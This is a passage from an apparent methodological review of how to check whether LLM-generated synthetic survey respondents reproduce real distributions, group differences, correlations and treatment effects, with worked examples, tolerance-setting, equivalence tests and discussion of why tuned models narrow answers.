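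da Silva and colleagues tested six open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and included Mixtral for comparison with the original study. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting answers, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was only 0.06. Structure was the weakest component in 159 combinations. Of the 164 combinations, 96 came from versions with extra training on German or Mexican survey answers, so these are not results from 164 different models.

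An accuracy of 0.83 is also lower than the baseline of giving every group the average distribution of all groups, which would score between 0.85 and 0.91, depending on the question. Only seven of the 164 combinations did better than this baseline. Any report of accuracy for groups should include it.

More variation between groups rarely meant better structure. Of the 52 combinations without the extra training or Mixtral, 43 had groups that were too alike and nine had groups that were too different. Only one of those nine scored above 0.1 on structure. These results suggest that adding variation would not be enough, although Boelaert and colleagues had identified the lack of it as the core problem.

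Chance differences in the survey data account for some of the low structure scores. The groups contain about 39 respondents on average, so even groups with identical views will appear to differ, and a perfect model would score below 1. Randomly splitting each group's real respondents in two and comparing the halves would roughly estimate the highest score to expect. But chance can't explain all the low scores, because GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall on religious attendance, which requires a structure score of at least 0.38. Its scores on the other three questions were between 0.27 and 0.42. Models can reproduce some group patterns, such as the narrower spread of life satisfaction at higher incomes in Powdthavee's study, so each question needs its own check.

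### Differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure whether countries are too alike or too different. For each question they average the countries' distributions, giving each country equal weight, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country and that average. The mean of these divergences is the *cultural divergence*. Dividing the generated figure by the human one gives

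cultural divergence preservation = generated divergence / human divergence.

A value below 100% means that countries are too alike, and a value above 100% means that their differences are exaggerated.

To test the measure, Chae and colleagues took real answers from six countries in the World Values Survey and multiplied each country's deviation from the average distribution by a known factor, γ. The last column below shows the resulting error against the original data, as a percentage of the typical error in LLM-generated data.

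| γ | Cultural divergence preserved | Error relative to typical model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 254% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 9.3% |

Removing every difference between countries produced less than a tenth of the typical model error. A researcher who looked only at each country's distance from its real distribution could therefore miss that national differences had disappeared entirely. The percentages in the middle column understate the size of the remaining deviations, because small divergences grow roughly with the square of the deviation. Shrinking the deviations by a fifth leaves about 0.8² = 64% of the divergence, and a value of 25% means the deviations are about half their real size.

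Chae and colleagues then compared three prompts, using four open-weight models on the World Values Survey questions and a personality test. A prompt that named only the country preserved 184 to 501% of the divergence between countries. Short character descriptions preserved 44 to 99%, and long lists of traits preserved only 14 to 59%. The long lists came closest to the real distributions within countries in six of eight comparisons, so a researcher who chose the prompt by that standard would usually have picked the one that made countries most alike. The lists used the same fixed set of traits for every country, so part of the similarity probably comes from giving every country the same mix of people.

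For the personality test, the lowest values may not reflect real differences between countries. The test used five answer options, three countries and 300 synthetic respondents per country. If a model used every option and gave the same distribution of answers for every country, sampling error alone would produce a divergence of about 0.0016 bits, a third of the human figure of 0.0047. With the long lists, three of the four models preserved 31 to 35% of the human divergence, about what chance would produce.

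Values above 100% can also be misleading, because they can come from too little variety within countries instead of exaggerated differences between them. The country-only prompt specified an average person from each country, so most answers within a country were probably the same. If everyone in one country answered 7 and everyone in another answered 8, the divergence would be 0.31 bits, 14 times the human figure for the World Values Survey questions, even though the averages differ by only one point.

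A value of 100% doesn't prove the data are right, either. With short character descriptions, Gemma-3-4B preserved 99% of the divergence on the World Values Survey questions, but its answers were far from the real distributions. Chae and colleagues also warn that the measure doesn't capture direction, so two countries' answers could be swapped without changing it.

### Race and income in simulated depression scores

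A single figure for all groups can hide opposite errors. Keough had four models answer as 120 kinds of patient, one for every combination of five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses. Each model answered 30 times per profile for each of two wordings, for 28,800 responses in total. The table compares the models' differences between groups with those in the US health survey, on the depression scale from 0 to 24.

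| Difference in average score | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

The models more than doubled the income difference but did not reproduce the Black–White and Hispanic–White differences, which were indistinguishable from zero in the simulated data. Results also varied between models, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini put Black patients about 0.2 points above White patients, while Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7 put them 0.4 and 0.6 points below.

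One weakness of the racial comparison is that Keough's simulated patients differed only in race, whereas the real racial gaps weren't adjusted for income. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower incomes on average, and people with low incomes have higher depression scores, so the real gaps might be smaller or absent among people with the same income. A fairer test would calculate the real gaps within each income level. It would also help to give the synthetic patients in each racial group a realistic mix of incomes, because the exaggerated effect of income could then make the racial gaps reappear.

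Correcting one group at a time would not fix these data. Keough added up the separate effects of race, gender, income and relationship status to predict the score for each combination, and the predictions were systematically wrong. Among high-income patients, for example, cisgender men scored 0.46 points above the prediction and transgender women 0.39 points below it. The checker therefore has to examine the combinations that matter to the study as well as each characteristic.

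### Combinations of answers

The same problem arises when a researcher studies how answers to different questions are related. In an example from Hou and Wang, half of all people answer yes to each of two questions, and everyone gives the same answer to both. If a model draws the two answers independently, both percentages will be right but the answers will no longer be related. The covariance, which measures how two variables move together, falls from 0.25 to 0, and the slope of a regression line falls from 1 to 0.

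Asking each question in a separate call can cause this error. For two answers Y₁ and Y₂ and a profile X,

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X)] + Cov(E[Y₁ | X], E[Y₂ | X]).

The first term measures how answers to different questions are related among people with the same profile. It is zero if the model answers each question separately from the profile alone. The second term comes from differences between profiles, and it can make the overall correlation look reasonable even when the first term is zero. The checker should therefore compare correlations within groups as well as in the whole sample. Asking all the questions in one conversation allows the answers to be related, but question order can then affect them.

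Synthetic data can match the averages given in the prompt and still get the relationships between variables wrong. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, three recent models received summary statistics on hip-fracture patients and wrote individual records. All three came within 0.2 years of the real average age of 85.6 and nearly matched the spread of ages. However, the correlations and regression results, which the prompt did not supply, differed substantially from the real ones. The test used patient records, but a survey researcher who supplies only averages faces the same problem.

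The broadest test, SSDataBench, comes from *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It compares data from 15 models with seven social science datasets, four of which follow the same people over time. The comparisons cover single variables, relationships between two variables, predictions from several variables, sequences of life events, and how those sequences vary with people's characteristics. Given little information about each person, the models tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simple types.

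LLMs had particular difficulty generating realistic sequences of life events. Hou and Wang report that these sequences almost never passed SSDataBench's tests against the real distributions, though the pass rate alone doesn't show how large the errors were. Only five of the 27 studies with human comparison data in their review examined relationships between answers, while 23 examined the distributions of single answers and 19 examined differences between groups.

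## Deciding whether the data pass

The checks so far produce numbers such as a spread ratio of 0.36 or a Wasserstein distance of 1.14 points. To decide whether the data pass, the checker also needs a rule for how large a difference is acceptable, which an ordinary significance test doesn't provide.

### Why a significance test cannot decide

A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the two populations were identical. A non-significant result can mean that the data match or that the sample is too small to reveal a difference, as with the KS test on 50 values from example A. A checker who counted non-significant results as passes could make almost any model pass by collecting less data.

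Very large samples make even trivial differences statistically significant. No model matches a population exactly, so every model would fail a significance test if the sample were large enough.

Data can also differ a lot from the real answers and still be good enough for a narrow purpose. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, built 1,271 synthetic respondents from people who had taken a Baltimore survey in 2025. GPT-4.1 answered 22 questions for the 2026 survey, and the team registered the model's predictions before any resident had answered. The synthetic and real answers differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions under the KS test, and some differences were very large. For example, 85% of synthetic respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

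But the team wanted to choose among draft questions, which only requires putting them in the right order. The rank correlation between generated and real data was 0.71 for average answers, 0.88 for the gap between city and county residents, and only 0.31 for how much people's answers vary. A researcher could therefore use these data to find questions that separate city from county residents, but not to find the questions on which people disagree most.

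### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the distance between two random samples of the same population. To measure it, the checker splits the real respondents at random into two halves, calculates the distance between the halves, and repeats this 1,000 times. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of synthetic counselling conversations, applies this method to 124 real conversations and keeps each one whole in the split, just as a bootstrap keeps whole clusters together. A synthetic dataset is inside the noise band if its distance from the real data is below the 95th percentile of the distances between halves.

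Splitting the data in half exaggerates the noise. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) explains that the expected distance between two halves is twice the distance between the full sample and the true population. Halving the number of respondents multiplies the error by √2, and comparing two noisy samples, instead of one noisy sample with the population, multiplies it by √2 again. The checker can correct for this by drawing pairs of samples from the real data with replacement, one the size of the real dataset and the other the size of the generated dataset.

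If example A had 1,000 real respondents, two halves of 500 would have an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.16 points. Two samples of 1,000 would average 0.11 and exceed 0.20 only 5% of the time, so the noise band ends at 0.20. The generated data, at 1.14, are far outside it, but the two subtler faults from earlier are inside. Removing the most dissatisfied people gives a distance of 0.10, and having too many 7s gives 0.16. Jensen–Shannon divergence detects both faults, since each gives 0.03 bits and the noise band for that measure ends at about 0.006. A result inside the noise band therefore rules out only the faults that the chosen distance can detect.

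Small groups need their own noise floor. Two random samples of 50 people from example A would differ by about 0.50 points on average, so most groups would fail a limit of 0.20 even if the model were perfect.

### Setting tolerances in advance

The noise floor is the smallest difference the data can reveal. The intended use should determine the *tolerance*, which is the largest difference the user can accept. For example, a health ministry planning services for people who score 4 or lower might accept an estimate of how many there are that is off by about a fifth, which means a tail ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

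The checker should write down the tolerances before looking at the generated data, because afterwards it is easy to justify a limit that the data happen to meet. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) recommend the same in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*. Several of them work for Artificial Societies, a company in this field. The team also recommends setting a lower and an upper limit for spread, and reporting separate results for groups chosen in advance, including the worst-performing one. They note that a group with only 30 real respondents can't support a strong conclusion in either direction.

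Published tolerances differ widely. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 0.09 points in example A. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares generated exam questions with real ones, allows 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.44 points in example A. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the tolerance as a fraction of the ordinary variation between human annotators. That is less arbitrary, but if the variation comes from a small survey's sampling error, poorer reference data would make the test easier to pass.

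### Testing for equivalence

An *equivalence test* assumes that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance unless there is strong enough evidence against this. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below the lower limit and one to rule out a difference above the upper limit. If each test runs at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the tolerance.

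In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), for instance, ratings of two audio systems on a five-point scale differed by 0.115 points, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229. It excluded zero, so the difference was probably real, but the whole interval was within the tolerance of 0.25, so the systems counted as equivalent.

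The data pass if the whole interval is inside the tolerance and fail if it is all outside. If the interval crosses a limit, the result is undecided and the checker needs more data. Suppose a model reproduced example A perfectly and the tolerance for the spread ratio were 0.9 to 1.1. With 50 values in each sample, a typical interval would run from 0.79 to 1.27, so the result would be undecided. With 1,000 values in each, it would run from 0.95 to 1.05, and the data would pass.

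Checking the tails takes even more data. The checker needs about 2,100 real and 2,100 generated values to have an 80% chance of showing that a perfect model's tail ratio for scores of 4 or lower is between 0.8 and 1.25. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a paper on language models used as annotators, likewise found that a two-sided equivalence test needed substantially more items than a one-sided test that only rules out a worse result.

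### Allowing for many variables

Testing many variables for differences produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% even if every variable matches. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Bafna and colleagues planned to compare five pairs of groups, so they used 0.05/5 = 0.01.

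Equivalence tests, by contrast, need no correction for multiple testing if the data must pass on every variable, because one bad variable is enough to fail the whole dataset. But good data can fail too. A good model with a 90% chance of passing on each of 20 independent variables has only a 12% chance of passing on all of them. If the checker instead plans to use whichever variables pass, false passes can accumulate, so each variable needs a wider interval (99.5% instead of 90% for 20 variables).

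The checker can test whether the rules are reasonable by running a second real sample through the whole procedure as if it were generated. If that sample fails on several variables, the tolerances are too strict for the amount of data.

### Baselines

The checker also needs to compare the generated data with the results of much simpler methods. The lowest baseline is *uniform answers*, where every option is equally likely. The generated data in example A did only slightly better, with a Wasserstein distance of 1.14 points, compared with 1.29 for uniform answers.

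*Resampled real answers* are a harder baseline to beat. For each question separately, the checker draws answers at random from the real ones. Each question then has the right distribution, apart from sampling error, but answers to different questions are no longer related.

A *Gaussian copula* keeps both. It replaces each real answer with the point at the same percentile of a standard bell curve, then calculates the correlations between questions on that scale. To create a new person, it draws a set of bell-curve values with those correlations and converts each one back to the answer at the same percentile. In example A, 9% of people score 3 or lower and 14% score 4 or lower. A draw of −1.2 becomes a 4, because 11.5% of a bell curve lies below that value.

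The last baseline is *supervised prediction*, in which a statistical method learns from real answers and predicts those of other people from their profiles.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 language models with several of these baselines. Their reference was a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about work. Each model answered as 100 of these employees, based on 11 facts about each person. An overall score from 0 to 1 combined the match on single answers, correlations, the consistency of related questions, an indirect effect and group differences.

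| | Overall score | Single answers | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 real people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 53 real people against the other 210 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Best language model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Resampled real answers | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The best model's score of 0.81 might look mediocre without the comparison between real people, but it seems close to the ceiling of 0.83 which that comparison gives. That ceiling is low partly because it rests on only 53 people. The real answers of the 100 simulated employees scored 0.89, although it helps them that they are also part of the reference. The best model also did much worse on single answers than every other row in the table. A classifier trained to tell synthetic respondents from real ones separated them almost perfectly for all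 37 models.

The copula had an advantage too, since it was fitted to 163 people's answers to the same questions. When such answers exist, it is a cheap alternative to a language model, but it can't simulate answers to a question that nobody has asked people yet. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend copulas for planning sample sizes and consider language models good enough for piloting the direction of an effect. Even that use calls for caution, because in their own study the pooled model data showed a significant effect for four of the seven indirect effects that were indistinguishable from zero among the employees.

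Supervised prediction is a good baseline for accuracy but a poor one for spread. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 28 answers from each respondent in a Taiwanese election survey and asked them to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions.

| | Exact answers | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | – |
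| Regression on demographics | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest on demographics and answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Language models | 47.6 to 52.1% | 0.67 to 0.85 |

The trained methods also lost variance, as the law of total variance predicts when a method outputs its best guesses. Ku and colleagues conclude that narrow answers come partly from the prediction task and not just from language models. This explanation is right, but a sample with a spread ratio of 0.72 is too narrow whatever the cause. The language models also had an advantage in the comparison, because their prompts included the real percentages for each answer. Even so, two of them had good average ratios only because questions with too little spread offset questions with too much. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, had a ratio of 0.32 on support for a strong leader and 1.24 on Taiwanese independence.

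### Matching the test to the use

In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi base the decision on the data's intended use. Filling in missing answers requires *predictive validity* (the right answer for each person), describing a population requires *distributional validity* (the right mix of answers), and studying how variables are related requires *substantive validity* (the right relationships, such as differences between countries). They give no combined score, because strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another that the user needs.

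They tested four language models on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about artificial intelligence, using the profiles of real respondents in 27 countries. The table shows general attitudes towards AI, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| | Correlation with individual answers | Error in mean | Spread ratio | Wasserstein | Correlation of country averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.23 | – |
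| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | +0.07 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | −0.18 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The best method depends on the purpose. The random forest predicts individuals best, GPT comes closest to the real distribution, and Gemini does best on differences between countries. These results don't hold for other questions, even within the same survey. On questions about specific uses of AI at work, all four language models were too negative by 0.26 to 0.69 points, and GPT's correlation for country averages fell to 0.19.

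D'Ecclesiis and colleagues call the overall picture "cautiously constructive", and there is good evidence for that. None of the language models had been trained on these answers, yet all put the education groups in nearly the right order. Each synthetic dataset was also enough to identify at least seven of the ten characteristics that best predict people's attitudes. Such data could help someone form hypotheses or develop a questionnaire before collecting real answers, much as in the Baltimore study.

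The framework doesn't set pass marks, though, and the result depends on them. The four models and three topics give 12 spread ratios, and only one is between 0.9 and 1.1. That ratio is Grok's for the effects of AI at work, where its mean was 0.42 points too low. The size of group differences was often wrong too. On general attitudes, the education groups in GPT's data were 1.8 times as far apart as the real ones, and in Grok's data 3.4 times.

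Kutzner and colleagues would apply a stricter test. Even for exploratory work, they require the averages, the spread and the reactions to question wording to fall within the human range in every relevant group. The Baltimore data would fail that test, although they gave good rankings for several properties of the questions. For a use as narrow as ranking draft questions, testing the ranking directly makes more sense.

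### Realistic answers and treatment effects

Synthetic data that pass as a description of a population may still be wrong about how people would respond to a change. Suppose support for a policy is 60% without a campaign and 62% with one. A model that gives 61% in both cases is off by one point each time but misses the two-point effect, while a model that gives 50% and 52% gets the effect right despite being off by ten points each time.

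Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using data from an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Participants saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none, and three small language models predicted their beliefs, policy support and actions. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were about 7% larger than those of two regression methods, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were 2.1 times as large. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

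Choosing the prompt that gives the most realistic individual answers could make the estimated treatment effect less accurate. Adding examples from similar respondents gave the smallest errors for individual answers with every model, but it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A researcher choosing by realism would have passed over a prompt that had the model reason through a psychological theory, even though that prompt reduced the treatment-effect error in eight of the nine combinations.

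Li and Ji judged realism mainly by the average error for individuals, which favours answers within a narrow range. Their study therefore doesn't show that data with the right spread and tails would do equally badly. It also used lightweight models and covered only climate attitudes and behaviour, although two smaller climate experiments gave similar results. Still, anyone who wants to use synthetic data to choose a campaign should first test the model on the known effects of similar campaigns.

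### Why generating more does not help

Extra draws don't correct a model's errors, as the dice study showed, and they can make a confidence interval more misleading. In Hou and Wang's example, 45% of people answer yes to a question, but the model answers yes 50% of the time. A 95% interval calculated from the generated answers should contain the true 45% in 95% of repetitions. It does so in 81.4% of repetitions with 100 independent draws, and in 10.9% with 1,000.

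The reason is that the average squared error of a generated share has two parts,

variance of one answer / number of draws + bias².

Here the mean squared error is 0.25/100 + 0.05² = 0.005 for 100 draws and 0.25/1,000 + 0.05² = 0.00275 for 1,000. The typical error, its square root, therefore falls from 7.1 to 5.2 percentage points, and more draws can never bring it below 5. More draws also keep shrinking the interval around 50%, until it almost never includes 45%.

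More draws from the LLM can turn an undecided equivalence test result into a pass or a fail, but the number of real respondents limits how much they help.

### A report card for example A

Suppose the data in example A come from 1,000 real people and 1,000 independent requests to the model. A health ministry wants to know whether it can use the model between survey years. It set the tolerances below before generating any data. The limit of 0.20 for the Wasserstein distance is the top of the noise band.

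| Check | Real | Generated | Result, with 90% interval | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.79 | 6.79 | Difference 0 (−0.12 to 0.12) | −0.2 to 0.2 | Pass |
| Standard deviation | 2.19 | 0.78 | Ratio 0.36 (0.34 to 0.37) | 0.9 to 1.1 | Fail |
| Scores of 4 or lower | 14% | 0% | Ratio 0 (0 to 0.02) | 0.8 to 1.25 | Fail |
| Scores of 9 or higher | 21% | 0% | Ratio 0 (0 to 0.02) | 0.8 to 1.25 | Fail |
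| Share of the most common answer | 22% | 50% | Difference 28 points (25 to 31) | −5 to 5 points | Fail |
| Wasserstein distance | – | – | 1.14 points | At most 0.20 | Fail |
| Improvement on uniform answers | – | – | Distance 12% smaller | At least 50% smaller | Fail |
| Differences between groups | – | – | Not tested | Set for each group | Undecided |

The ministry could report the generated average for this question, but if it planned services from the same data, it would expect nobody to score 4 or lower, even though 14% of people do.

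## Why the values narrow, and what repairs change

Whether a repair can help data like those in example A depends partly on where the variety was lost. One cause is asking for a single best guess per profile, which narrows the values even if the model has no flaw. But models also gave too narrow a range in the dice study, where the prompt told them which distribution to draw from, so there must be other causes.

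### Causes in the training text, the tuning and the decoding

News reports and statistical releases usually give an average rather than the full range of answers, so a model has more chances to learn the average. The clearest evidence is the narrow range of Llama-3's inflation answers. According to the Towards Data Science article, Dalloul and Pfeifer trace it to price tables, news about the surveys and academic papers that repeat the results. Rillo's results suggest, however, that memory isn't the whole explanation. Models also state distributions more accurately than they sample from them, so they must have learned more about the spread than their individual answers show.

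After this first stage of training, companies usually tune a model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and the company adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared two versions of Meta's Llama-2, a base model that only continues text and a tuned chat model. Each version generated 100 fictional customers at a temperature of 1. The chat version's customers had less varied names, demographic details and product reviews. Both versions were first trained on the same text, so that text can't explain the difference. However, the study tested only one small model, and it can't show which stage of tuning reduced the variety, because the chat version had also been trained on example conversations.

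The mathematics of preference tuning suggests how it could happen. If base(y) is the probability of answer y before tuning and r(y) is the reward for that answer, the ideal result of the usual method is

tuned(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its original probabilities. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite evidence that raters favour replies that the base model was already likely to give, even among equally correct ones. Suppose this preference adds α × ln base(y) to the reward. The tuned probability is then proportional to base(y)^(1 + α/β), which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

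Suppose a base model reproduced the real column of example A exactly, and α equalled β. Tuning would then square every share and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The share giving the most common answer would rise from 22% to 34%, the share scoring 4 or lower would fall from 14% to 4%, and the spread ratio would be 0.71. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix the narrowing, because it comes from what the raters prefer.

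The effect of tuning on variety differs by task and model. Skobelev and colleagues cite one study in which RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of replies to general instructions. In another, the largest loss of variety came at different stages of tuning for different models.

The broadest evidence comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, ranging from moral dilemmas to opinion surveys. For a single question, their score is

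S = 100 × (1 − TV(real, model) / TV(real, uniform)),

where TV is the total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100, and giving every option the same share scores 0. Example A would score −81, because its total variation distance from the real data is 0.47, while that of uniform answers is only 0.26. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

Tuning improved the match on questions where most people agree and worsened it where answers are widely spread. Hu and colleagues attribute this to tuned models following instructions better but concentrating probability on too few answers. Going back to an untuned model is therefore not an easy repair. The untuned Qwen2.5-72B scored lower overall (13) than the tuned version (28). Part of that gap may come from the method, since the team read token probabilities from the untuned models but asked the tuned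 ones to state percentages.

*Decoding*, the step that turns probabilities into text, can remove more variety if the temperature is low. But answers can be too concentrated even before decoding. Skobelev and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer options directly from four small tuned models. They calculated the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question would match, then divided it by the chance that answers from two real people in the same demographic group would match. For the whole of example A, this ratio is 2.6. Across three large surveys, three of the models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, so tuned models' answers aren't always too concentrated.

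### Repairs to the prompt and settings

#### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but it also moves the average. At a temperature of 2, the generated column of example A would change from 5, 28, 50 and 17% for scores 5 to 8 to about 12, 28, 38 and 22%. The spread ratio would rise from 0.36 to 0.43, and the mean would fall from 6.79 to 6.70. Both tails would still be empty, because no temperature can produce an answer that has zero probability. Even if the temperature were high enough to make all four scores equally common, the ratio would be only 0.51. A real model usually gives the other scores a small probability, so they would appear as the temperature rose, but the mean would then drift towards 5.5, the middle of the scale.

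Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, correct this drift. If pₖ is the model's probability for option k and rₖ is the score of that option, their method calculates

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β × rₖ),

where T sets the spread. This β has nothing to do with the one in preference tuning. It tilts the probabilities towards higher or lower scores until the mean is back where it started. In the example above, β would be about 0.10. For each survey question, the team chose T using only the other questions. The adjusted distributions came much closer to the human ones, with the same average answers as before.

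*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that adjusting the temperature helped GPT match the overall distributions in a Bank of England survey quite well. Neither result shows that the right people gave the unusual answers, because adjusting the temperature changes the probabilities of answers but adds no information about who is dissatisfied or expects high inflation.

#### Richer profiles

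More detailed profiles help the model tell people apart, but only a little. Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 empty profiles, demographic profiles or full records of each person's earlier survey answers. The model predicted 0.1% of the variation around each question's average with empty profiles, 2.2% with demographic profiles and 4.4% with full records. Even with full records, the spread of its answers was only 63% of the human level. A simple regression that used the same records, but also learned from other people's answers to each question, predicted 9% of the variation.

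The values narrow partly because people's opinions are often specific to the question. Someone may like jazz more than most people but dislike cilantro, and neither would be clear from a general description. When people answered the same questions again, 61% of the variation around the averages persisted. Of that, 55 percentage points were specific to particular questions, and 6 came from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part. It did much better on questions about support for policies, so a profile is most useful when it covers the subject of the question.

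With this in mind, Abels and colleagues described synthetic respondents using the real answers that people in ten countries had given to questions about values, such as religion and authority. This improved the average answers, most of all for countries such as Ghana that are poorly represented in training text. The answers also varied more than when the prompt named only the country, but still much less than real ones, so the team added the temperature correction.

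#### Reasoning

More reasoning before the answer improved neither result. On SimBench, a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5, slightly below the standard version's 40.8, and Hu and colleagues found no general benefit from extra computing time per answer. In Ahn and colleagues' data, telling the model to reason step by step did not improve on the 4.4%.

#### Sampling by code and published statistics

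When a program draws the values, a researcher can set the distribution from published statistics instead of leaving it to the model. If example B's prompt or program gave the real median and the real standard deviation of log income, the generated incomes could have the right spread and tails. The relationships between income and other variables would still be missing unless the researcher supplied them too.

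The hip-fracture study, *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*, tested how well models can reproduce patient data from the kind of summary statistics that studies publish. The researchers selected 1,000 Japanese hospital records and calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of nine numerical variables and the percentages for three categorical ones. They gave three models these figures, but no correlations, and asked each for 1,000 patients with clinically plausible relationships between the variables.

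| | Real | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in means (in standard deviations) | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Average error in correlations | – | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Correlation between amount of therapy and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained when predicting real patients | 26% | 17% | below 0 | 15% |

The last row shows how well a regression fitted to each dataset predicted how independent real patients were when they left hospital. For the real dataset, the patients being predicted were left out of the fitting. The regression fitted to Claude's data did worse on real patients than predicting the average for everyone. Yet the same kind of regression explained 63% of the variance within Claude's data, so the synthetic patients were far more predictable than real ones. The prompt included the means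 but not the correlations, yet GPT had the largest errors in the means and the smallest in the correlations. Each model produced only one dataset, so another attempt might change the ranking.

Matching the real mean and standard deviation did not guarantee a distribution with the right shape. On a score from 0 to 100 for independence at admission, the real patients and Gemini's both had a mean of 15.9 and a standard deviation of 26.6. But the median was 5 for the real patients and 0 for Gemini's, and the top quarter scored above 15 among the real patients and above about 26 among Gemini's.

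Gemini's means are also too accurate to come from random draws. With 1,000 random values per variable, the means would miss their targets by about 0.025 standard deviations on average. Claude's average error was 0.027, but Gemini's was 0.001, so some process must have adjusted Gemini's values to fit the targets. The researchers had not asked for code, but they could not rule out that the services had run hidden computations.

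### Repairs to the model itself

#### Fine-tuning on survey answers

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, here real people's survey answers. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on answers from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, the median ratio for repeated answers was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. The improvement also held for respondents whose answers the team had left out of the training. Small training sets could make the ratio worse, as with Qwen3.5-2B, which started near 1 but rose to 2.2 on the General Social Survey before it recovered.

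They also proved that repetition must approach the human level as the model's distribution approaches the real one. If C is the chance that two answers match,

|C(real) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(real to model),

with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in natural logarithms. The guarantee is loose, since a divergence of only 0.01 still allows the chance of a match in example A to rise from 14% to 24%. It also works in only one direction. A model can have the right amount of repetition and still favour the wrong answers.

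Ahn and colleagues found a case where fine-tuning improved the spread of answers but made almost everything else worse. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's answers to one set of questions, then used it to predict how people from the same pool would answer in new studies.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Generated spread as a share of human spread | 63% | 93% |
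| Question-specific differences between people, share of variance predicted | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Correlation between generated and real question averages | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Average error in question averages (0 to 100 scale) | 8.6 | 20.3 |

After the repair, the typical error in a question's average more than doubled and the extra variation mostly went to the wrong people, although the first row alone would suggest that the repair had worked. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini also became worse at predicting differences between people, as the share it predicted fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

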